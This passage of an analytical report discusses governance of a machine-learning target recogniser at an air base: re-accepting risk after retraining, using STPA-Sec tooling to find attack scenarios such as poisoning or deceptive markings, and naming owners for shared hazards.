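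The standard allows a program to change its software after a risk has been accepted, but the program must get any revised risk accepted. The government must keep a record of the configuration that supported a risk acceptance for the life of the system. Kapusta and colleagues propose that programs agree in advance how they will review modifications, including retraining, and what should trigger a reassessment. At the air base, the program could leave the launch block unchanged and put a retrained recogniser into service after a fixed set of safety and attack tests. Until those tests were finished, a second operator could confirm each launch. This safeguard would be only a procedure, but it would be temporary, and an official could accept the risk for that period.

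Safety engineers also tend to know little about attacks. In the aircraft study, Pereira and colleagues found STPA-Sec's prompts too abstract to suggest some attack scenarios, so they built a tool that links possible causes to known kinds of attack. It helped systems engineers find more security scenarios than STPA-Sec alone. But cybersecurity experts still had to decide which attacks could produce which causes, which Pereira and colleagues describe as difficult. The tool can also suggest only attacks that somebody has already entered into it. For a recogniser, the team would also need someone who knows machine learning, because a network expert may never have designed a deceptive marking.

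The most common practical objection is that a shared problem ends up with no owner. The record for the air base addresses this by naming one person for the whole hazard and another for each hostile cause. If the program protection lead fails to get the poisoning test done, the system safety lead has to notice and cannot close the hazard. But being named in the record does not give anyone money or authority. The sensor engineer may own the spoofing problem and still be unable to make a different contractor change the transponder. The program manager then has to step in or take the unresolved risk to the official who would have to sign to accept it.
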